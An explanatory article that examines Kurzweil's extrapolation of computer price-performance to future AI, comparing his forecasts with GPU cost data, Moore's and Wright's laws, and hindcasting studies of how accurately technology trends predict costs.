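# Faith or Forecast? The Argument over Extrapolating Technology Trends to Future AI

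## What is the pocket-computer argument for future AI?

The pocket-computer argument is an extrapolation from the history of computer hardware to the future of artificial intelligence (AI). An ordinary phone outperforms machines that once filled a building. People who make the argument infer that computers will keep improving at a similar pace and will eventually think as well as humans, and then better.

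The argument's best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked on AI since the early 1960s. He made the hardware comparison in *Expect exponential progress*, an April 2008 op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor. In 1965, all of MIT's students and faculty shared a computer that occupied its own building and cost $11 million in 2008 dollars. Four decades later, the computer inside a cellphone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computation. Kurzweil forecast another billionfold gain per dollar over the next 25 years, or by 2033.

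Forecasters call this method trend extrapolation. They assume that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has in the past. The quantity here is price-performance, or how much computation a fixed sum of money buys.

### Doublings and straight lines

Small numbers make the vocabulary easier. Suppose a machine does 1,000 calculations a second and costs $100, which comes to 10 per dollar. Six years later another machine does 4,000 and costs $50, or 80 per dollar. Price-performance has risen eightfold. That is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2) in six years, so the doubling time is two years. In general:

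doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(growth factor)

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, and linearly when it increases by the same amount. Kurzweil likes to show the difference by counting. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he pointed out that thirty steps of one take you to 30, while thirty doublings take you to a billion.

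An ordinary chart can't show both ends of such a run, so forecasters use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the value by the same factor. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, each an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) above the last. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. Kurzweil's main chart runs from a German computer of 1939, which managed 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, to a recent Nvidia chip, which manages about half a trillion. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*, he calculates this as a 75-quadrillionfold gain for the same money.

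An exponential curve has no knee. The belief that it has one is a common misreading, which Kurzweil encouraged in a Barcelona talk by placing the present "at the knee of the curve" (transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, 2025). On an ordinary chart the curve seems to bend, but the bend moves whenever someone rescales the vertical axis, and on a logarithmic chart the curve becomes a straight line. Later doublings do matter more to a person waiting for a result. Kurzweil's 2008 op-ed gives the example of the Human Genome Project. Halfway through the project, researchers had collected 1 percent of the genome, which looked like failure, but seven more doublings would carry them past 100 percent. The first of those doublings, from 1 percent to 2, was the same proportional increase as the last, from 64 to 128, but only the last would complete the genome.

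### Seventeen months or ten

A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Thirty doublings in the 43 years from 1965 to 2008 is one every 17 months. Kurzweil then forecast thirty more in 25 years, or one every 10 months.

So he was predicting that the trend would speed up. At a steady 17-month pace, the gain over 25 years would be about 170,000-fold, roughly a six-thousandth of what he forecast, and the second billionfold gain would not come until 2051.

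Kurzweil (2006) had already described this acceleration two years earlier, calling the growth "double exponential", meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, so each generation arrives sooner. Still, the op-ed puts the current pace at a doubling "about every year", and 25 yearly doublings make 34 million, a thirtieth of a billion. To reach a billion, the doubling time would have had to drop below a year almost at once and stay there. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives it as about sixteen months.

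The starting figure is also less reliable than it looks. A millionth of $11 million is $11, which is a price for a chip but hardly for a phone. Using an illustrative price of $200 for a handset, the gain since 1965 falls from a billion to 55 million, and the doubling time lengthens to 20 months. Kurzweil's 2006 count implies a similar doubling time. Based on instructions per second alone, he found 24 doublings of price-performance since his arrival at MIT, a gain of about 17 million. All of these gains are huge, but a few months' difference in doubling time, compounded over decades, makes forecasts differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

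Moore's law is narrower than Kurzweil's claim, though many people use the name for both. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Journalists usually quote eighteen months, a blend of the two that Moore never gave, according to *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). Kurzweil's claim covers every kind of computation, back to the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 American census.

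### The moon-landing version

The comparison more often involves a spacecraft. The physicist Michio Kaku has said that a cell phone has "more computer power than all of NASA back in 1969", and people repeat the line on every moon-landing anniversary.

The usual comparison is with the Apollo Guidance Computer, which was carried in both the command module and the lunar module. ibiblio's *The Apollo spacecraft* lists its working memory as 3,840 bytes, less than a page or two of plain text. The Conversation's *Would your mobile phone be powerful enough* found that a 2019 phone had about a million times the working memory and seven million times the storage. BGR's *Is An iPhone Actually More Powerful Than NASA's Apollo 11 Computers?* puts the memory ratio at nearly three million for the newer iPhone 17 Pro.

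Speed is harder to compare. The Conversation gives the phone "over 100,000 times" the processing power, but the clock rates it lists, 2,490 megahertz and 0.043, give a ratio of about 58,000. Clock rates don't measure how much work a processor does per tick, so the real ratio is probably larger. NASA also had five IBM mainframes on the ground, each about 250 times faster than the guidance computer, according to Google's (2012) tribute to the Apollo program. Together they were equivalent to about 1,250 guidance computers. By either ratio, one phone is at least forty times faster than all five mainframes combined, which supports Kaku's claim if "all of NASA" means the machines that ran the mission.

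Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and AI skeptic who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that such comparisons "usually grossly underestimate the difference" in a column excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quadrillion Mainframes On Your Lap*. He compared a 2021 laptop with the IBM 7090, a mainframe that a few universities had bought by 1961. The laptop is about 100,000 times as fast and costs a six-thousandth as much, so a dollar buys some 600 million times the processing. Brooks put the whole gap at a factor of a quadrillion after allowing for the mainframe's tiny memory and the human operators who would have had to keep swapping its tapes.

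Frank O'Brien, who wrote a book on the Apollo computer, raises a different objection to the comparison. "How do you define power?" he asks in Nextgov's *Your Smart Toaster Can’t Hold a Candle to the Apollo Computer* (2019). The guidance computer could communicate with 150 devices aboard the spacecraft. Its programmers, a team of 350 at the peak, got it to run five to seven virtual machines at once in two kilobytes of memory. When a radar sent it bad data during the Apollo 11 descent, it discarded the data and continued the landing. A smart doorbell has far more raw speed but could not land a spacecraft. O'Brien judges a computer by whether it can do its job, and much of the guidance computer's ability to do so came from the people who wrote its software.

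### Four claims in one

O'Brien's complaint points to a gap between faster hardware and more capable machines, and the argument has to cross it. Written out, it contains four claims:

1. Computer hardware has improved enormously. *Objection:* the size of the gain depends on what one counts, and raw speed is a poor measure of usefulness.
2. Hardware will go on improving. *Objection:* early exponential growth looks just like the start of an S-curve, which begins the same way and then levels off.
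3. More hardware yields more intelligence. *Objection:* speed does not help if nobody knows what program to run.
4. Machines will therefore match people and pass them. *Objection:* a machine can improve at everything researchers measure and still lack abilities that they do not.

Almost nobody disputes that hardware has improved, but the S-curve objection holds that the improvement will level off. Kurzweil responds that when one computing technology has reached its limits, another has replaced it. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, for example, and then switched to transistors. He counts five such technologies in a row, the fifth being the integrated circuit. In 2009 he expected chip features to stop shrinking by around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. The four past transitions are real but limited evidence, and they don't show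 that the next replacement will be ready when engineers need it.

The argument depends most on the step from hardware to intelligence, which Kurzweil skips in the 2008 op-ed. He never mentions AI there and goes straight from computing speed to solar power, disease and poverty. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made similar forecasts, was more explicit in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998): "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and judged that the retina does the work of a computer running 1,000 million instructions per second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated 100 million million instructions per second for the whole brain, a level one can look for on a hardware chart.

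John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's own adviser, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's joking estimate that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, trends in processor speed can't be used to predict when intelligent machines will arrive, because nobody can predict when the breakthroughs will come.

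Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that the hardware forecast was "pretty non-controversial" and that the more interesting issue was the software. He expected a second exponential trend to solve the software problem. Brain scans were getting sharper every year, and by 2029 they would show researchers how the brain works. More recently he has multiplied hardware gains by software gains. If a dollar buys ten times as much calculation, and a better method needs only a tenth as much of it, the combined improvement is a hundredfold. Researchers now treat the two separately. They call the calculation used to train or run an AI system compute, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as 2.5 × 4.1. A program that does a million of these every second for ten seconds uses ten million FLOP. Researchers call the gain from better methods algorithmic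 progress.

None of these units measures intelligence. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to score and compare systems. Suppose a system answers 45 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly one year and 90 the next. It has not become twice as intelligent, and it cannot score 180 the year after. Even a perfect score shows only that the system can answer those 100 questions, and concluding that it is as capable as a person takes further evidence. Brooks is enthusiastic about hardware but stops extrapolating at about this point. *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, where he gives one-line summaries of his columns, also lists one summarized as "Everyone is misjudging how far along AI is" and another that asks whether computation is even the right way to think about cognition.

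### Possible, likely, soon, inevitable

People who argue about the conclusion often mean different things by it. Calling human-level AI *possible* means that nothing in physics or logic rules it out. Calling it *likely* adds a probability. Saying it will come *soon* adds a date, which depends on a rate of progress and a defined endpoint. Calling it *inevitable* means that no war, law, shortage or loss of interest could prevent it.

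Kurzweil's best-known forecast, made in 1999, is that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, which is a claim about *soon*. Asked in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) why he had got it right when others had not, he replied, "Because I have a graph". He had assumed that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and used the graph to find the year when computers would reach that speed. He also recalled that experts at a Stanford conference held in response to the prediction agreed that such machines would come (about 80 percent of them, he said in Barcelona), but guessed on average that it would take a hundred years. By his account, then, most of the experts accepted *possible* and *likely* but disagreed with him about the date.

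Brooks recommends something close to confidence about the long run and doubt about the schedule. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses an adage by Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's main example is computers.

Kurzweil has come close to saying *inevitable*. He told the museum that the chart shows an "inexorable progression", with no visible effect from the Depression, two world wars or the Cold War. That is good evidence of a sturdy trend, but it cannot show that nothing will ever break the trend, because the record includes only shocks that computing survived. At MIT in October 2025, he still cited exponential growth as his reason for confidence that innovations would keep coming at remarkable speed, according to MIT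 News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*.

Critics who call this kind of confidence an article of faith mean that believers treat the trend's continuation as settled and would keep believing in it whatever the next measurements were. These critics object to how people hold the belief, which could still be true. Their criticism is milder than calling the whole outlook a religion.

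## Did hardware improve as the comparison predicted?

Hardware kept improving after 2008, but far more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. His op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor implied a doubling every 10 months, so by December 2026 a dollar should have bought about five million times as much computation. The actual gain is between 160-fold and 4,000-fold, depending mostly on what counts as a calculation.

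### The gain per dollar since 2008

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and were first designed for video games. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives each GPU's theoretical top speed, using 32-bit numbers (about seven digits), per dollar of purchase price. Prices are in 2024 dollars and exclude electricity and cooling. Ponce (2026) charted these data in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* and found that the best GPU on the market went from roughly 500 million calculations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, which means performance per dollar doubled about every two years. At Kurzweil's pace, the gain would have been about 150,000-fold.

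*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-center chips from 2007 to 2025, the kind that AI companies mostly buy. Per dollar, 32-bit speed rose by 31 percent a year and 16-bit speed by 41 percent, or 50 percent for programs that can use sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. The per-dollar analysis leaves out about a third of the chips because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for them. Adjusting for inflation, which the paper does not do, would raise the total gains by roughly half.

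The table extends each rate over the 18.6 years from April 2008 to December 2026.

| Computation per dollar | Gain per year | Doubling time | Gain over 18.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2008 forecast | 129% | 10 months | 5,000,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's own chart, 1939–2023 | 56% | 19 months | 4,000-fold |
| Nvidia data-center chips, 16-bit with sparsity | 50% | 21 months | 1,800-fold |
| Nvidia data-center chips, 16-bit | 41% | 24 months | 580-fold |
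| Best card from any maker, 32-bit | 38% | 26 months | 380-fold |
| Nvidia data-center chips, 32-bit | 31% | 31 months | 160-fold |

On Kurzweil's schedule, the 580-fold gain should have arrived by the end of 2015. His deadline for a billion-fold gain is 2033, so the forecast has not failed yet, but price-performance would have to double about every four months to meet it.

His own chart doesn't support the forecast either. The version in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* ends with a Google computer that performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, which works out to a doubling every 19 months since 1939. He calls the result "an absolute straight line", which means a constant doubling time, but the 2008 forecast required the doubling time to shrink. Using the Nvidia chip that he added in a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post reduces the doubling time only to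 18 months, because a better chip makes little difference over so long a period.

Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, independently found nearly the same rate, 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. He also found that computation had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, so a forecast extrapolated from that record in 1935 would have missed the much faster improvement that followed.

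### Is the trend speeding up?

Some people still defend the accelerating curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that studies of GPUs capture only one technology as it matures, while Kurzweil's longer chart includes the jumps from one technology to the next. The post fits a curve whose doubling time had already dropped below a year and projects a gain of roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold for a plain exponential.

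After three years, the accelerating curve should have produced a gain of about 19-fold and the plain one about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Its dashboard, updated in November, still gives that rate (Epoch AI, 2026). Over three years, that rate produces a 3.3-fold gain, and the top of Epoch's range, 66 percent a year, produces a 4.6-fold gain. Both are much closer to the plain curve. A new kind of computer could still arrive before 2030, but performance would then have to rise much faster to catch up with the accelerating curve.

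In a reply to the post, an AI researcher who used to design chips suggests that the doubling time has been getting longer. The first hundredfold gain in price-performance after 1997 took six years, the second nine, and the third eleven, which works out to doubling times of 11, 16 and 20 months. Kurzweil was writing not long after the fastest of these periods, which makes his forecast easier to understand.

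Data on ordinary processors also give Kurzweil some support. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that the price of Intel's processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, while their performance rose by 29 percent a year. Together, these figures imply that performance per dollar doubled about every 10 months, the rate he needed. But economists usually adjust such prices for quality. If these prices were adjusted, the 42 percent already includes the better performance, and the doubling time is 15 months.

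People who extrapolated the slowdown made the opposite mistake. Using data up to 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the most computation a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, whereas it had previously grown tenfold every four years. At the slower rate, the gain since 2008 would be between 15-fold and 70-fold, which is lower than every figure in the table. Ponce's chart shows the fastest improvement after 2017, when AI Impacts' data ended.

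### Rougher numbers and narrower chips

Much of the recent improvement came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Shorter numbers need less storage and circuitry, and AI developers have been moving to them, according to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

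The speed of Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, depends on the number format and the circuits used. In data from Epoch AI, the chip does 16 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers and 31 trillion with 16-bit numbers. It does 120 trillion, about eight times its 32-bit speed, if the 16-bit work runs on its tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small grids of numbers and add up the results. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while the first tensor cores did 64 of each.

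AI models spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, so they do benefit from the gain. Programs that do other work benefit much less. Between the V100 and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025, tensor-core speed rose about 21-fold, but ordinary 32-bit speed rose only fivefold.

Nvidia's own figures come closest to Kurzweil's forecast. Huang's law, named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a thousandfold gain in AI computing speed over eight years, a doubling in slightly less than 10 months. It compares a 2016 chip doing 19 trillion 16-bit calculations a second with a 2024 chip doing 20,000 trillion 4-bit ones, with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for another factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130-fold. This doesn't account for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's top chips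 rose by 23 percent a year, or about fivefold in eight years. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 25-fold, a doubling every 20 months, which is close to the other estimates.

Engineers cannot keep cutting bits, either. They have halved 32 three times to reach 4, and only two more halvings are left before they reach a single bit. Quality has already suffered. SemiAnalysis found that models served on Nvidia's chips did worse with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers. Even with the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic, the 1,800-fold gain in the table rises only to about 7,000-fold, some 700 times short of the forecast.

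Arithmetic is also the part of the chip that has improved most. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9 percent a year and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out, by 8 percent. Over 18.6 years, those rates give gains of only about fivefold and fourfold. A processor that has to wait for data gets little benefit from being faster. In 2026 slides on Stanford's website, the computer architect John Hennessy expected hardware to fall further behind Moore's law, "particularly for memory technologies". He noted that the newest memory moves more data at once but does not shorten the wait before the data starts to arrive.

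### Why smaller used to mean faster

Moore's original claim was about cost. In 1965 he observed that each generation of chips had a number of components at which the cost per component was lowest. Putting fewer on a chip wasted packaging, and putting more on meant that defects ruined too many chips. He expected the cheapest number to rise from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years because some of the growth had come from engineers packing components more cleverly, and little wasted space was left.

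Both forecasts concerned the number of components. Computers also got faster because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by 30 percent and lower its voltage by 30 percent too:

- Each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit.
- Each can switch about 1.4 times as fast, because the electrical signal has less distance to cover.
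- The energy per switch depends on the transistor's capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to about a third (0.7 × 0.7² ≈ 0.34).
- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses half as much (0.34 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5).

For about three decades, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so total power stayed the same. Chips got faster without running hotter, and old programs sped up without anyone rewriting them.

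This stopped in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the voltage at which it switches on. At a supply voltage of about one volt, the leakage became too great. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many into the same area produces twice the heat. Intel gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since then.

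Engineers still had more transistors with every generation, so they used them to put several processors on one chip, and later to build GPUs and tensor cores. This helps only when a job can be split into parts that run at the same time, and AI workloads split very well. But the extra speed now requires more power. Nvidia's top data-center chip used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025.

Transistor shrinking has slowed too. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), the cost of each logic gate (a small group of transistors) has fallen more slowly than Moore's law predicts since about the 28-nanometer generation of chips, and density has lagged since about the 14-nanometer generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that GPUs have outpaced Moore's law. That is true of their speed, but their 16-bit performance per dollar doubles every two years, the pace Moore gave for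 components in 1975.

### More researchers for every doubling

Even when Moore's law held, it became much more expensive to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity had halved about every ten years.

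The line on a chart of transistor counts is straight because companies kept adding researchers, which they could afford because the chip market was also growing. The chart doesn't show that added effort. Another four decades at the same rate would require another 18-fold increase in researchers, to more than 300 times the original number.

The industry may have kept to Moore's law because it had planned to, and Moore himself came to call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published a shared roadmap of the feature sizes they expected to reach and when. Making a smaller transistor requires printing machines, chemicals and design software that are all ready at about the same time, and a supplier who is two years early has nobody to sell to.

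The roadmap probably explains the regularity of progress better than the progress itself. Kurzweil points out that computing followed his line for 40 years before anyone noticed it, so nobody can have been aiming at it during that time. Planning also could not remove physical limits. The 2001 roadmap had clock speeds passing 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but heat kept ordinary processors well below half of that. Research effort rose, as one would expect if companies were trying to meet a schedule, but companies that were simply competing might have spent just as much.

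Moore's law, unlike a planet's orbit, depended on thousands of people deciding each year that the next step was worth paying for.

### Brooks's iPod

Rodney Brooks gives an example of a trend that stopped. In MIT Technology Review, he recalls that while running MIT's AI laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing $400 or less had. It rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20, 40, 80 and finally 160 in 2007. He would then extrapolate a few years ahead and ask what people would do with all that memory in their pockets. Extending the trend to 2017, he gets 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256 and cost much more than $400.

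His extrapolation is a little too steep. Going from 10 to 160 gigabytes in five years is four doublings, or one every 15 months. Ten more years at that pace gives about 41,000 gigabytes, and reaching 160,000 would have required doubling every year. The iPhone fell short of both figures by a factor of well over a hundred.

Brooks says an exponential can collapse because it reaches a physical limit or because there is no longer an economic reason to continue. Growth in iPod storage ended for the second reason. Once a device could hold anyone's music, photos and videos, few people would pay for more. Storage kept getting cheaper, and by 2017 a portable disk with 4,000 gigabytes cost little more than $100, so Apple could have sold a pocket device with far more storage if there had been enough demand.

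AI chips are closer to the first kind of trouble. In 2017, Brooks thought silicon was already near its limit, with components so small that quantum effects start to dominate. Nvidia's largest chips are also about as big as the printing machines can make, so since 2024 the company has joined two of them together. Still, the ultimate limits may be a long way off. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar of its price, and assumes a ceiling of 10²³. That leaves room for a 100,000-fold gain, or about 17 doublings, which would take more than 30 years at the current pace. The ceiling comes from an estimate of the minimum energy a calculation could use, with electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, and another constraint could stop the gains sooner. But a billion times the 2008 level would be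 more than a hundred times even this ceiling.

Demand, meanwhile, has grown. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody has yet found a natural limit on demand for AI like the one on the size of a music collection. Spending could still fall if the companies buying the chips stopped expecting to earn the money back.

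One kind of calculation on these chips has already followed the iPod's pattern. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for simulations that need great accuracy, but AI has little use for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, apparently because Nvidia was giving chip space to circuits that AI customers wanted more.

Strong demand can also slow the improvement in performance per dollar, because buyers desperate for chips will pay more. Epoch AI found that Google's TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own use, delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025. This is partly because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit.

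## How accurate is trend extrapolation, and in which technologies?

Trend extrapolation predicts costs well enough to be useful, as long as the technology has a record of steady improvement and the forecaster gives a range. The range is wide, about a factor of two in either direction after ten years for solar panels. Forecasts of what people will invent, or how they will use a cheaper technology, have a poorer record, and graders usually find that fewer than half came true.

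### Six formulas and 62 technologies

The standard test is hindcasting, in which a researcher hides the later years of a price record, predicts them from the earlier years and measures the error. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and compared six formulas:

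- Moore's law, in its general form: cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.
- Wright's law: cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for airplanes in 1936.
- Wright's law with a one-year delay.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on the current year's production, so the savings come from working at a larger scale.
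- A formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that uses both cumulative and annual production.
- A formula by Nordhaus that uses both cumulative production and time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law just behind. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance and showed up mainly at long horizons. The test also favored Wright's law by using the true production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but it had two explanations to balance against each other and was fitting noise. Its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

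Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum, whose costs barely change, were among the easiest to forecast.

Forecast errors also grow with the number of years ahead. Nagy and colleagues compared the logarithms of forecast and actual costs, so that a forecast of double the actual cost counts the same as a forecast of half of it. The square root of this error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead, which means the error itself grows at an increasing rate. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

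### What happens if production stalls?

Moore's and Wright's laws forecast almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production of some device doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts its cost by 20 percent. The cost then falls by 20 percent every two years, which is also what Moore's law would predict. In general:

μ = ω × r

Here r is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is how strongly cost responds to that growth, and μ is the resulting yearly change in the logarithm of cost. Nagy and colleagues estimated the three numbers separately and found that the equation held closely across their data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got the same result for 51 products. They also showed that Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's only if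 production growth fluctuates a lot, and it fluctuated too little in their data.

The two laws make different predictions when production stops growing. Suppose the company making this device has built 100 units so far, 29 of them in the past year, and then holds production at 29 a year. The total will take 3.4 years to double, nearly 7 more to double again, and nearly 14 more to double a third time. After those 24 years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will have fallen by 49 percent. Moore's law predicts a fall of 93 percent, because it doesn't depend on production. If the factory closed, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost.

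This matters for extrapolating the price of AI chips. Spending on them rose 15-fold in less than three years, according to the Epoch AI data in the previous section. If investors lost interest, Moore's law would predict the same yearly gains as before, while Wright's law would predict a slowdown. Hindcasting can't show which is right because the databases contain very few technologies whose production stalled.

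Production may not drive the whole process. Falling costs also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies that had barely entered production. Research can continue without mass production, though it still needs funding.

### From a single date to a range

A straight line through past prices treats a bad year as temporary, with the price soon returning to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that shocks last. Each year the cost takes its usual step down, plus or minus a random shock, and the next step starts from wherever it landed. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift:

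log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of a shock (its standard deviation). To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the average change. The expected squared error is:

error² = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from getting the slope wrong, a mistake that does more damage the further one extends the line. With only five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the brackets contain 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from misjudging the slope. With 33 past changes they contain 20 + 12.

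Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Shocks tend to persist, so a bad year often leads to another. They added a correction for this and chose its strength to match the observed errors. The overall size of the errors is therefore partly fitted rather than predicted, but their growth over time is a real test of the formula, and it matched. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to check.

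Their data on solar modules, the panels without the installation, make a good worked example. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. The logarithm of the cost had been falling by 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15, and the record contained 33 yearly changes. A forecast for 2023 goes as follows:

1. Ten years of drift lower the logarithm by 1.0, which multiplies the price by 0.37. The central forecast is 30 cents.
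2. The basic formula gives a squared error of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29. The correction for persistent shocks raises this to 0.53, and the square root is 0.73.
3. An error of 0.73 in the logarithm is a factor of about 2.1. There are therefore two chances in three that the 2023 price will be between 15 and 62 cents.

The same calculation also gives a range of dates for the price to reach 30 cents. Made in 2013, the central forecast would have been 2023, with a range from 2018 to about 2036. The price actually reached 30 cents around 2020. The range extends further after 2023 than before it because uncertainty grows over time, so a slower fall in price than expected delays the date more than a faster one brings it forward.

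How well a trend predicts dates depends on how fast it moves as well as how noisy it is. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates from each technology's full record. Its last column divides the typical shock by the yearly improvement, which expresses the shock in years of progress.

| Technology | Change in cost per year | Typical one-year surprise | Surprise in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
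| Transistors | −39% | 27% | 0.5 |
| Hard disks | −44% | 38% | 0.6 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 46% | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 129% | 1.0 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Geothermal electricity | −5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Primary aluminum | −2% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | 25% | none |

Across the whole dataset, technologies that improve faster also have larger surprises. Transistor prices are therefore harder to forecast than aluminum prices, but it is easier to forecast when transistors will reach a given price. A typical surprise sets transistors ahead or back by about six months of progress, and aluminum by four years. This helps the pocket-computer argument, because a doubling or halving of price hardly matters next to a gain of several orders of magnitude. It helps less when the forecaster gets the slope of the trend wrong, as Kurzweil did in 2008.

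### Technologies that never enter the data

These results come from technologies that survived long enough for somebody to measure them. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both price and production data for a product whose basic unit had stayed the same. Inventions that failed within a few years could not qualify, nor could those that researchers promised for decades but nobody managed to sell.

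Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, gasoline, crude oil and corn. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement from each technology's complete record. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which trends would last, so the published errors are probably somewhat smaller than a real-time forecaster's would have been.

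They checked whether the results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly deleting a random half of them, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. This shows that the findings don't depend on a small group of technologies, but it can't correct for technologies that were missing from the data to begin with.

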